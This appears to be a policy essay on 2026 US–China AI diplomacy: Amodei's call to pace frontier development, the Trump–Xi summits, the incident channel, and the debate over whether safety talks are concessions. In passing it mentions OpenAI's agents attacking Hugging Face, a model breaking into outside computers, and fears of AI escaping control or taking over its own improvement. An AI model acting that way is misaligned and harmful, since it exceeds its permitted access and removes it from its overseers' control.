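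Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he thought there was plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian countries, in a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and either risk losing control of their AI or, if they avoided that, be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking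 equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation.

This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using the lead for safety work, and it has the same difficulty. Amodei wanted a year or two for safety work, but Anthropic had put the American lead at several months, or perhaps somewhat more. A slowdown that stayed within the lead would therefore end well before the work was done, unless the lead grew or China slowed down too. That explains why the same essay calls for both tighter chip controls and coordination with Beijing. The third step, which the essay treats as the hardest, may therefore also be the most necessary to the plan.

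Amodei asked for less from China than from his American competitors. He wanted verified coordination where possible. In a CBS News interview that Shultz describes, he gave the example of a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought the two countries could probably manage. Such a treaty would be worth having, but it would not slow the development of more powerful models.

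### Rivals in favour, the president against

Altman and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay almost immediately. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, also supported the call and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. They had agreed on a direction but not yet on a rule and, as Leicht and Singer pointed out, the industry still had to decide what "paced" development meant. A limit could apply to models' capabilities, to the compute used to build new ones, or to how a company divides its resources between building models and running them. If one large company refused to join, the world could still face almost as much risk as before.

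Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins". He told reporters on a trip to Ireland that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' concerns a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". On 14 September he repeated the charge in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang had also dismissed the risks as overblown. Mark Zuckerberg was also trying to join the debate, though Shultz doubted that Meta's models were good enough for it to matter.

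Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hold back newer ones. If a lab found its unreleased models frightening, he wrote, it could slow down without anyone's permission. That is a fair point, and Anthropic's first step needed no permission, but it doesn't address why the companies want coordination, which is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to labs that don't. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in October, saying that the labs must take responsibility for their risks.

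Trump and Sacks, his former adviser, also contradicted each other. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thought the rules would protect them from competition. Yet administration officials were evidently prepared to hold back a leading American model when they judged it dangerous themselves. In June the administration had used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

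On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI a year earlier. Trump and Xi agreed on their dialogue and incident channel the same month. Amodei welcomed both. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He continued to reject a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

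### A gift to China, or a Cold War script

Leavy (2026) made the most direct case against pacing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published on the British website UnHerd. He argued that a country can win the race either by owning the open-weight models (which anyone may download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on, or by reaching superintelligence first. He thought Amodei's plan would damage American chances of both.

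Leavy's stronger point is about open-weight models. China already leads in them, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. It is hard to have inspectors approve each model, and let its owner withdraw it later, when the model is already on thousands of computers. If the rules covered only American companies, developers abroad would have one more reason to choose Chinese models. The point about superintelligence is weaker, because Amodei's limit is supposed to stop the slowdown before China catches up. It would be stronger as an objection about how the lead is measured, since a government that overestimated the lead by a few months could accidentally lose it.

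Neither objection is about talks with China. Leavy saw Amodei's first two steps as a gift to Beijing even though they involve no agreement with it. The view that diplomacy is a concession seems to be one instance of a broader belief that whatever slows American companies helps China. Trump had also expressed that belief when he cancelled the May signing.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator interviewed by the state-run Global Times, said that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while proposing to cut off its chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Chinese officials could denounce the chip controls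 and still benefit from a slowdown, but their complaint shows that they read the essay mainly as a plan to contain China.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that Beijing will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to bargain for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Amodei, like the Biden officials at Geneva, instead treats the chip controls as fixed and asks China to cooperate regardless. Leicht and Singer expect Beijing's position to soften if Chinese companies begin to find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

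Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questioned the danger that the lead was supposed to prevent. He agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei went from "China might lead" to "China could dominate" without explaining the steps in between. Drones, for example, need factories, minerals and trained crews as well as good models. Bauschard also pointed out that when Amodei writes about safety, he fears that advanced AI will escape its makers' control, but when he writes about Chinese domination, he assumes that it will obey its government. Amodei does mention both possibilities for Chinese AI, so this inconsistency is smaller than Bauschard suggests. The complaint about missing steps is correct, and it applies to most of the texts since 2024.

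### Who profits from the race and from the pause

Technology companies have invoked the race to promote policies ranging from export controls and military contracts to weaker regulation, according to Transformer. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety rules. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, but each said its policy would help the United States beat China, so that argument does little to show which policy is better.

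Anthropic's version suited its commercial interests. The company competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times, and distillation lets a competitor copy expensive work at low cost. Quartz read even the January essay on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement". The call to slow down was open to the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to go public, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but didn't think the industry should police itself.

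Sacks suggested that the labs may also have been motivated by fear of the enormous liability they would face if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability law exists to make companies afraid of causing harm, so a company that slows down for that reason is responding as it should.

The support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk is some evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, because companies that are behind have little to gain from freezing the current ranking. It isn't decisive, because they could all gain from rules that kept out newcomers. Anthropic's own concessions also matter, but Puel called them modest, while noting that no lab had previously made such commitments unilaterally, and having evaluators in the office does not in itself slow development. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since a slowdown would probably reduce its chip sales, so anyone who discounts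 Amodei's position because of his motives should discount Huang's too.

Some of these claims depend more on the companies' word than others. Outsiders could examine the Hugging Face incident, and the evaluation group METR published an investigation of it. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development rests mostly on what the labs report about themselves. The claim that a Chinese lead would cause harm has the least evidence behind it, although all these texts make it and it has been the most useful to the companies in Washington.

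In November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier AI development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would test his sincerity better than an essay, because the limits would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. He said the company had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily.

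## The AI talks at the three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Over those six months, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. American officials also reported an understanding on military uses of AI. The Trump administration still aimed to win the AI race, and it tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

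### Beijing in May: talks from a position of strength

The first summit took place on 14 and 15 May. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American and Chinese officials would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal hackers. He called the two countries "AI superpowers", Semafor reported, but said America was "the undisputed leader in the world". In his view, this lead made the talks possible.

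Bessent thought the United States could talk safely because it was ahead, whereas people who see the talks as a concession worry that they will make it lose its lead. A country that is ahead can raise a shared danger without seeming to beg for a slowdown, and its rival has a reason to listen. The argument suits an administration that wants both to win and to talk, but it makes talks depend on the lead. A government that thought its lead was shrinking would have to talk less, at the very time Chinese models were becoming more useful to a terrorist. A lead is also not enough by itself, since the United States was ahead in 2024 too, when the Geneva talks ended after one meeting.

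Shortly before the summit, Bessent had said that the United States must set the global standard for AI. The two statements are compatible if "best practices" means American practices that China then adopts, but they are harder to reconcile if the two governments work the practices out together. In November he said he expected the countries to "exchange" best practices, which sounds more like working them out together.

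China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance for the benefit of the whole world. Bessent had described a much narrower subject. The two governments' accounts of the Woodside summit in 2023 had differed in the same way.

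The White House published its written account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days before Guo spoke. It opened with stability and confidence "for businesses and consumers" and an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced few major new deals and that future meetings would be about managing tensions and limiting risks.

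Some people in China had wanted official talks for months. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the two governments to revive their dialogue on AI. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Just before the summit, the official newspaper People's Daily listed AI safety and climate change as shared challenges for the two countries. In the United States, Semafor found that opinion did not split strictly along party lines. Even supporters of talks were wary of trusting China, and sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

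### Who needed the talks more

In June, Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By that ranking, accidents and misuse come second, and a safety measure that slows American companies is usually not worth adopting. An exchange of views would barely slow them, so he could consistently rank the risks this way and still prepare for talks.

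Officials planned the first session for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. Bessent argued the opposite, that the talks were possible because America was winning. Willingness to talk fits both explanations, so it is poor evidence of who is ahead. Both governments could also present the meeting at home as proof of strength, which probably made it easier to hold.

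### The first session, in New York

Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the Washington summit. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round of talks covered tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment.

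The two governments restarted their AI talks as part of a trade negotiation. At Geneva, technology officials had led the American side and a diplomat had led the Chinese side. The new negotiators were close to both presidents and already met regularly. The new format also put AI risk in a forum where the two sides normally trade concessions. Roytburg reported that loosening the chip controls was among Xi's main requests that week, and a trade negotiator is more likely than a safety specialist to ask what chip concessions a safety agreement is worth.

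### "Exactly where it is"

Trump gave no hint of an agreement in his public statements that week. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the 24th, hours before he met Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department).

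A few hours later, Xi contradicted Trump while standing next to him at the White House, saying that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and to ensure that its development was "always under human control". Roytburg noted that this closely matched what the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and other speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. Xi's statement let Beijing look like the responsible party while Trump was claiming that China shared his hands-off approach.

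Trump's post can be reconciled with his officials' proposal if he meant that he wanted no new rules for American companies, because a notification mechanism binds only governments. His remark about the Justice Department is harder to defend. Prosecutors can punish an American who misuses a model, but they can do little about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. A warning from Beijing would be more useful in that case.

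### One dialogue with two names

The White House released the results late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI match almost clause by clause, which suggests that officials agreed most of the wording in advance. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

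The dialogue is called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. China's list uses "AI" throughout and omits the agreement on terminology that the White House announced. Three days later, a Chinese spokesperson still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

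Someone who knew only the usual meaning of "superintelligence" might think the American text left out models already in use. American officials were preparing to report "SI incidents" to counterparts who expected to hear about AI incidents, and the US government did not yet have a legal definition of SI.

The dates also differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and Xinhua said "in November 2026". Both used the word "next", so they count the New York meeting as the first session.

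Soon after the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Washington had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. The administration was willing to deal directly with China on risks that it would not discuss in a body with the power to make rules. Kratsios had taken much the same position at the Security Council in 2025.

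### A channel for undefined incidents

Berkowitz reported that some observers compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or what a warning should contain. As of 17 November, officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

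Whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face earlier that year would call for a warning to Beijing depends on how a reportable incident is defined. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, so the White House could reasonably have decided that the attack was a matter for the companies and told Beijing nothing. By November Bessent was using a broader test, that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The attack would probably meet that test. A broader definition makes the channel more useful, but it also obliges each government to admit more embarrassing failures to its main rival.

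Amodei and Altman had asked the Security Council for something similar on 23 September. Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei wanted a global alert system as the last of several steps, after a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and after governments had built ways to verify each other's commitments. Trump and Xi adopted a two-country version of the alert system without the ban or the verification. This was easier politically because an alert channel doesn't require either government to accept inspectors.

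The same summit also advanced a separate military channel. According to China's list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the working groups it set up, which could keep disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's plans for Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from the third summit. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command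 of them.

This went further than anything in the September texts, which mention only views and incidents. Exchanging test methods would mean sharing safety practices, which the Biden administration had mostly excluded from the Geneva talks in advance. It is also more demanding than the subject Bessent named in May, keeping models from terrorists. Officials can do that mainly through security at the companies, but to compare tests they have to discuss what their countries' models can do.

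However, Bessent was describing what he expected. According to Xinhua's report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), he said the countries were still establishing the dialogue.

### Minimum guardrails

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed a definition. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress SI and would not allow them.

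In September he had been reluctant to add any new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so his language had softened in eight weeks. It is hard to say more, because a guardrail could be a rule for companies, a promise between governments, or just the incident channel they had already agreed to set up. Neither government has said which it means, so there is nothing to comply with yet.

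The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In its one sentence on AI, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, though it does report agreement between the two sides on other matters, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The White House published fact sheets after the other two summits but does not appear to have published one on Shenzhen, so the American account consists of what Trump and Bessent told television interviewers.

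### The unwritten understanding on military AI

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents wanted people to have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and had ruled out letting SI take major military action on its own. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from either government contains the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work.

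Bessent described the agreement in two ways during the interview, the first much broader than the second. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at a missile. Later he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That covers only the start of a large operation, which no government is likely to hand over to software anyway. Under that wording, an officer who approved an AI's plan in ten seconds would count as involved.

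Even the narrow version is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement, because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima statement in writing, so breaking it would embarrass either of them. This time Beijing has published no commitment. Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general sentence about human control. Or the presidents may have agreed on exactly what he described and left their armed forces to write it down, perhaps in the memorandum on crisis communication that they had promised in September.

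Bessent denied that competition would interfere with this agreement, saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using in cyberattacks. In May he had said that the lead made talks possible, and now he described it as protection in case they failed. By either argument, the United States should stay ahead whatever China agrees to. That is hard to reconcile with a mutual limit on frontier AI, which would require the United States to hold back some of the progress that he was counting on for defence.

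### Tighter chip controls three days earlier

On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Anthropic had complained about this gap in May. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply, and he thought these companies were probably many years behind.

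The timing may not have been a message to Xi. Nvidia was facing a scandal over spying allegations, and Reuters reported that Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had voiced different views on chip restrictions afterward. Still, the administration did not hold the measures back for the summit. Biden had also tightened the chip rules close to his own meetings with Xi.

Xi had raised the chip controls at both earlier meetings, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chips. He may have objected in private. He may also have cared more about the trade truce, which was due to expire in January and which the two leaders agreed to maintain. Or he may have decided that Chinese companies would soon need American chips less.

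### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public sign that the dialogue met, at least as a separate meeting of officials. It was still due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview on 20 November mentions a session.

Whether the promised exchange took place depends partly on what the governments meant by it. When the September fact sheet came out, The Korea Times interpreted the exchange as the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent's statement that the summit would "advance" the dialogue allows the same reading. If a conversation between the presidents counts, the exchange took place on 19 November. If the governments meant a working session in which officials compared test methods or agreed who would answer an alert, they either missed their date or met without announcing it. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December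 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How far the results go, and what they cost

Most of the results belong to the two least demanding levels of safety diplomacy.

| Result | Level reached | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: agreement to hold talks on AI | Exchange of views | Chinese foreign ministry statement; Bessent on television |
| Washington: the dialogue | Exchange of views | Both governments' lists |
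| Washington: the incident channel | Incident channel, agreed but with no sign yet that it is working | Both governments' lists |
| Comparing tests of advanced models | Shared safety practices, if it happens | Bessent's November speech |
| Shenzhen: "minimum guardrails" | None that anyone can identify | Trump on television |
| Shenzhen: humans in military decisions | A limit, without verification or an agreed text | Bessent on television |

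The military understanding is the only result that resembles a mutual limit, and it doesn't provide for inspections. It may still be useful, since neither government is likely to want software to start a war. None of the results restricts how fast either country may build more powerful models.

No published text shows the United States giving anything in return. China did not get the looser chip controls that Xi wanted in September, and two months later the controls were tighter. According to Domino Theory, Washington had not agreed to sell China more advanced chips such as Nvidia's B30A either. The two governments did discuss lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but those cuts were reciprocal, covered non-sensitive goods and were a separate item in both September lists. Outsiders cannot rule out a private link between items in such a broad negotiation. The United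 States did add one word to its text between May and September, changing "fairness and reciprocity" to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the wording that China's list also uses.

Xi's call for human control of AI, made in front of the cameras at the White House, was effective mainly because Trump had spent the morning arguing against guardrails. The talks may have hurt Washington's reputation by giving Xi that platform, but he could have made the speech anywhere.

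Outside experts disagree about whether chips and safety should stay separate. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for an AI safety pact, Domino Theory reports. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, warned that a strategy that blames Chinese progress on loopholes and authoritarian ambition would "make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Xi's willingness to meet Trump three days after the new restrictions suggests that talks between the presidents can survive them. But Triolo was writing about technical dialogue, and there has been no public sign of a technical meeting since September.

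## Why talks on risk are seen as concessions

In all five cases, Americans wanted to stay ahead of China, but for different purposes, so they had different things to fear from talks.

| Case | What counts as winning | What the lead is for | View of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | The largest possible lead in chips and a few other technologies | Military advantage | Useful for exchanging views, with chip controls and technical collaboration left out |
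| Race essays and scenarios | For Aschenbrenner, reaching superintelligence well before China | Time for safety work, then dominance | For Aschenbrenner, a deal after victory; for some of his critics, earlier contact |
| AI Action Plan | Most of the world running on American technology | Control of standards, profits and military benefits | Absent from the plan; officials reject global governance |
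| Lab leaders | Democracies staying ahead of authoritarian states | Military security, leverage and time for safety work | Welcome, preferably from a long way ahead |
| 2026 summits | Staying ahead of China | Bargaining strength and protection from Chinese models | Acceptable for views and incidents, with no limit on frontier AI |

Talking with China is not a loss in itself under any row of the table. Resistance starts with agreements that could slow American companies. The Trump administration was the most hostile to international rules, apparently because it disliked regulation of any kind. Its Action Plan doesn't fit the pattern one would expect, since a government competing for customers can tolerate a short delay more easily than people who need every month of the lead for safety or defence.

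### Six arguments against an agreement

The concession reading combines six arguments that rest on different facts, so one can fail while another holds.

The simplest reason is relative speed. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants limits on AI partly because it is behind, and that slowing everyone else while it speeds up "generates net advantage for China". American politicians make a similar argument about domestic rules. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium on AI development would lose the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). That week Trump complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the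 only "guardrail" AI needs*). Neither man was discussing talks with Beijing, but anyone who believes that regulating AI at home helps China will probably believe the same of a treaty.

Some defenders of the race regard the American lead as a safety measure. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that "the key to global AI safety is continued American leadership in AI innovation", mainly because McBride and Thierer expect a world in which China decides the direction of AI to be less free. Anthropic describes a more practical mechanism, in which the lead gives democracies time to set rules for frontier AI. In its good scenario for 2028, China can't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. If safety depends on the lead in this way, an agreement that shortens the lead makes the world less safe, whatever safety measures it contains.

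The next argument is that China would cheat and nobody could catch it. Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that any agreement limiting Chinese AI "would be impossible to verify". He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Dodge and Hochberg see a legal asymmetry as well. American courts and agencies enforce treaties against American companies, while the Communist Party can decide that Chinese companies need not comply. They also point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon,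 with nothing for an inspector to count. (A footnote explains that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.)

McGuire is also the main defender of the claim that Beijing joins safety talks to get chips. He thinks it sees them as "an opportunity to increase its access to technology". As evidence, he cites the Geneva talks, where by his account the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The complaint is on record, though not all of the Chinese delegates were diplomats. Beijing's requests at later summits support his broader point that it wants the controls loosened.

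Talks may also improve China's standing. Dodge and Hochberg call China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization a chance for Beijing "to pose as the architect of governance" while speeding the spread of technology to itself and its allies. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that as China's approach to regulation spreads, Chinese companies will find exporting easier and American ones will face higher costs and more political trouble. Both texts are about China's proposals to the world. Applying them to a meeting between two governments assumes that other countries will trust Beijing's rules more after seeing Washington discuss AI risk with it.

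The last argument is about American domestic politics. McBride and Thierer cite an international convention on AI and human rights, signed by the Biden administration, whose members must "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures to carry it out. A promise made abroad can therefore become a rule for American companies. They also worry that foreign governments might press the United States to give up some free speech protections in the name of AI safety. Lawfare describes a related belief in Washington, that regulating American companies while China leaves its own alone would be "unilateral disarmament". The article argues that this is a fallacy, though it concedes that heavy-handed rules can slow a fast-moving field and protect established companies.

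### From talking to signing

Most of these writers support talking to China. McGuire accepts a dialogue if it deals only with safety and Washington tightens its export controls at the same time. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety "wise". Dodge and Hochberg argue against arms control. Anyone who claims that talking is itself a concession needs a reason to think it will lead to a larger one.

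One reason talks on risk are seen as concessions is that, as the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* put it shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, "productive dialogues can drift into binding constraints". The paper supported talks but opposed any formal agreement resulting from them. It raised particular concerns about Treasury Secretary Bessent leading the American side, arguing that finance officials are used to returning with frameworks and measurable commitments and know little about AI safety. After the September summit, Kratsios also worried that talks could drift into binding constraints.

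Some supporters of talks do hope that small steps will lead to larger ones. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with exchanges of information that require little of either government, then building up to "genuine technical and political cooperation". But a government has to agree to each step, and so far US–China talks on AI have had too little momentum, as the long gap after Geneva showed. A government worried about drifting into larger commitments should decide in advance which ones are off limits rather than refuse to meet.

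### What each level could cost

The table applies the six arguments to the four levels of safety diplomacy.

| Argument | Exchange of views | Incident channel | Shared safety practices | Mutual limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing helps whoever is behind | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Costs the lead if one side slows more |
| The lead is the safety measure | No effect | No effect | Costs some of the lead if a method also improves models | Costs safety if the gap narrows |
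| China would cheat | Nothing to break | China might send no warnings | China might take more than it gives | Could cost much of the lead |
| Beijing wants chips | Costs the lead only if Washington pays | Same | Same | Same |
| Talks lend China standing | Some prestige | Some prestige | Some influence over standards | Some influence over rules |
| Talks abroad bring regulation at home | No effect | Companies may have to report incidents | Companies may have to adopt the practices | Companies face binding rules |

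The United States can give away information in an exchange of views, and as the leading country it has more to reveal. But American officials choose what to say, and they learn something too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks offer valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, even officials who care only about winning have a reason to attend.

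In a related criticism, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that McGuire judges a dialogue about risk as if it were an arms-control negotiation. The talks are bound to disappoint by that standard, because China won't accept limits and the United States can't verify compliance. They could still succeed as a way for each government to learn what the other fears, even if neither promises anything.

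A warning sent through an incident channel may reveal a weakness. If one side reports that a model has broken into outside computers, the other learns roughly what the model can do. China could also accept American warnings and send none back. That would be unfair, but it would hardly affect the race, since a warning doesn't give China chips or model weights. The United States might still benefit from sending a warning if a Chinese company then fixed a vulnerability before an attack spread.

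Chips are different because Beijing could demand them at any level, even in return for attending a meeting. Whether the United States gives anything up depends entirely on Washington's answer. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argued against trading chip access or tariff truces for promises about AI risk. One can follow that advice and still favour talks. The chip controls survived the Geneva meeting and all three summits of 2026, but a future president might not refuse such a demand, especially one who already sees chip sales as a way to win.

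Prestige could bring China some market share if other governments adopted its standards, but it would do little for China in a race to AGI. Boycotting talks wouldn't necessarily deny Beijing prestige, since Beijing can more easily present itself as the responsible power when Washington refuses to discuss the risks.

The worry about domestic regulation has the least to do with China. An exchange of views requires no new law, and the president can set up an incident channel between government offices, although it would work better if companies had to report their accidents to the government. Opposition to such a requirement is an ordinary disagreement about regulation and would exist even if China had no AI industry.

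### Safety topics that give away little

Shared safety practices are harder to judge, because some methods also make models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps models refuse dangerous requests and also makes them better assistants. A country that taught this method to a rival would improve the rival's products.

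Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for topics without this problem. They asked four questions about each topic:

- Could the work push forward the abilities of frontier AI everywhere?
- Could it help the rival more than the country that is ahead?
- Could it expose secrets, for instance about weapons or the weak points of a power grid?
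- Could it give a partner the chance to do harm, such as hiding a back door in shared software?

Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas to be less risky than the others they considered. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. A method for proving how much compute a company used to train a model doesn't make the model any better. The main danger is what inspectors might see during a check, such as a data centre's hardware or security systems. A partner might also build in a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance later. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

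The other area is protocols, which are written procedures and best practices. These give away little because they mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom. The new US–China channel still has no published version of either, so agreeing on them is the most obvious next step for the two governments and one of the safest. Camp and Bachman report that unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have already produced a growing glossary of AI terms for use in future negotiations.

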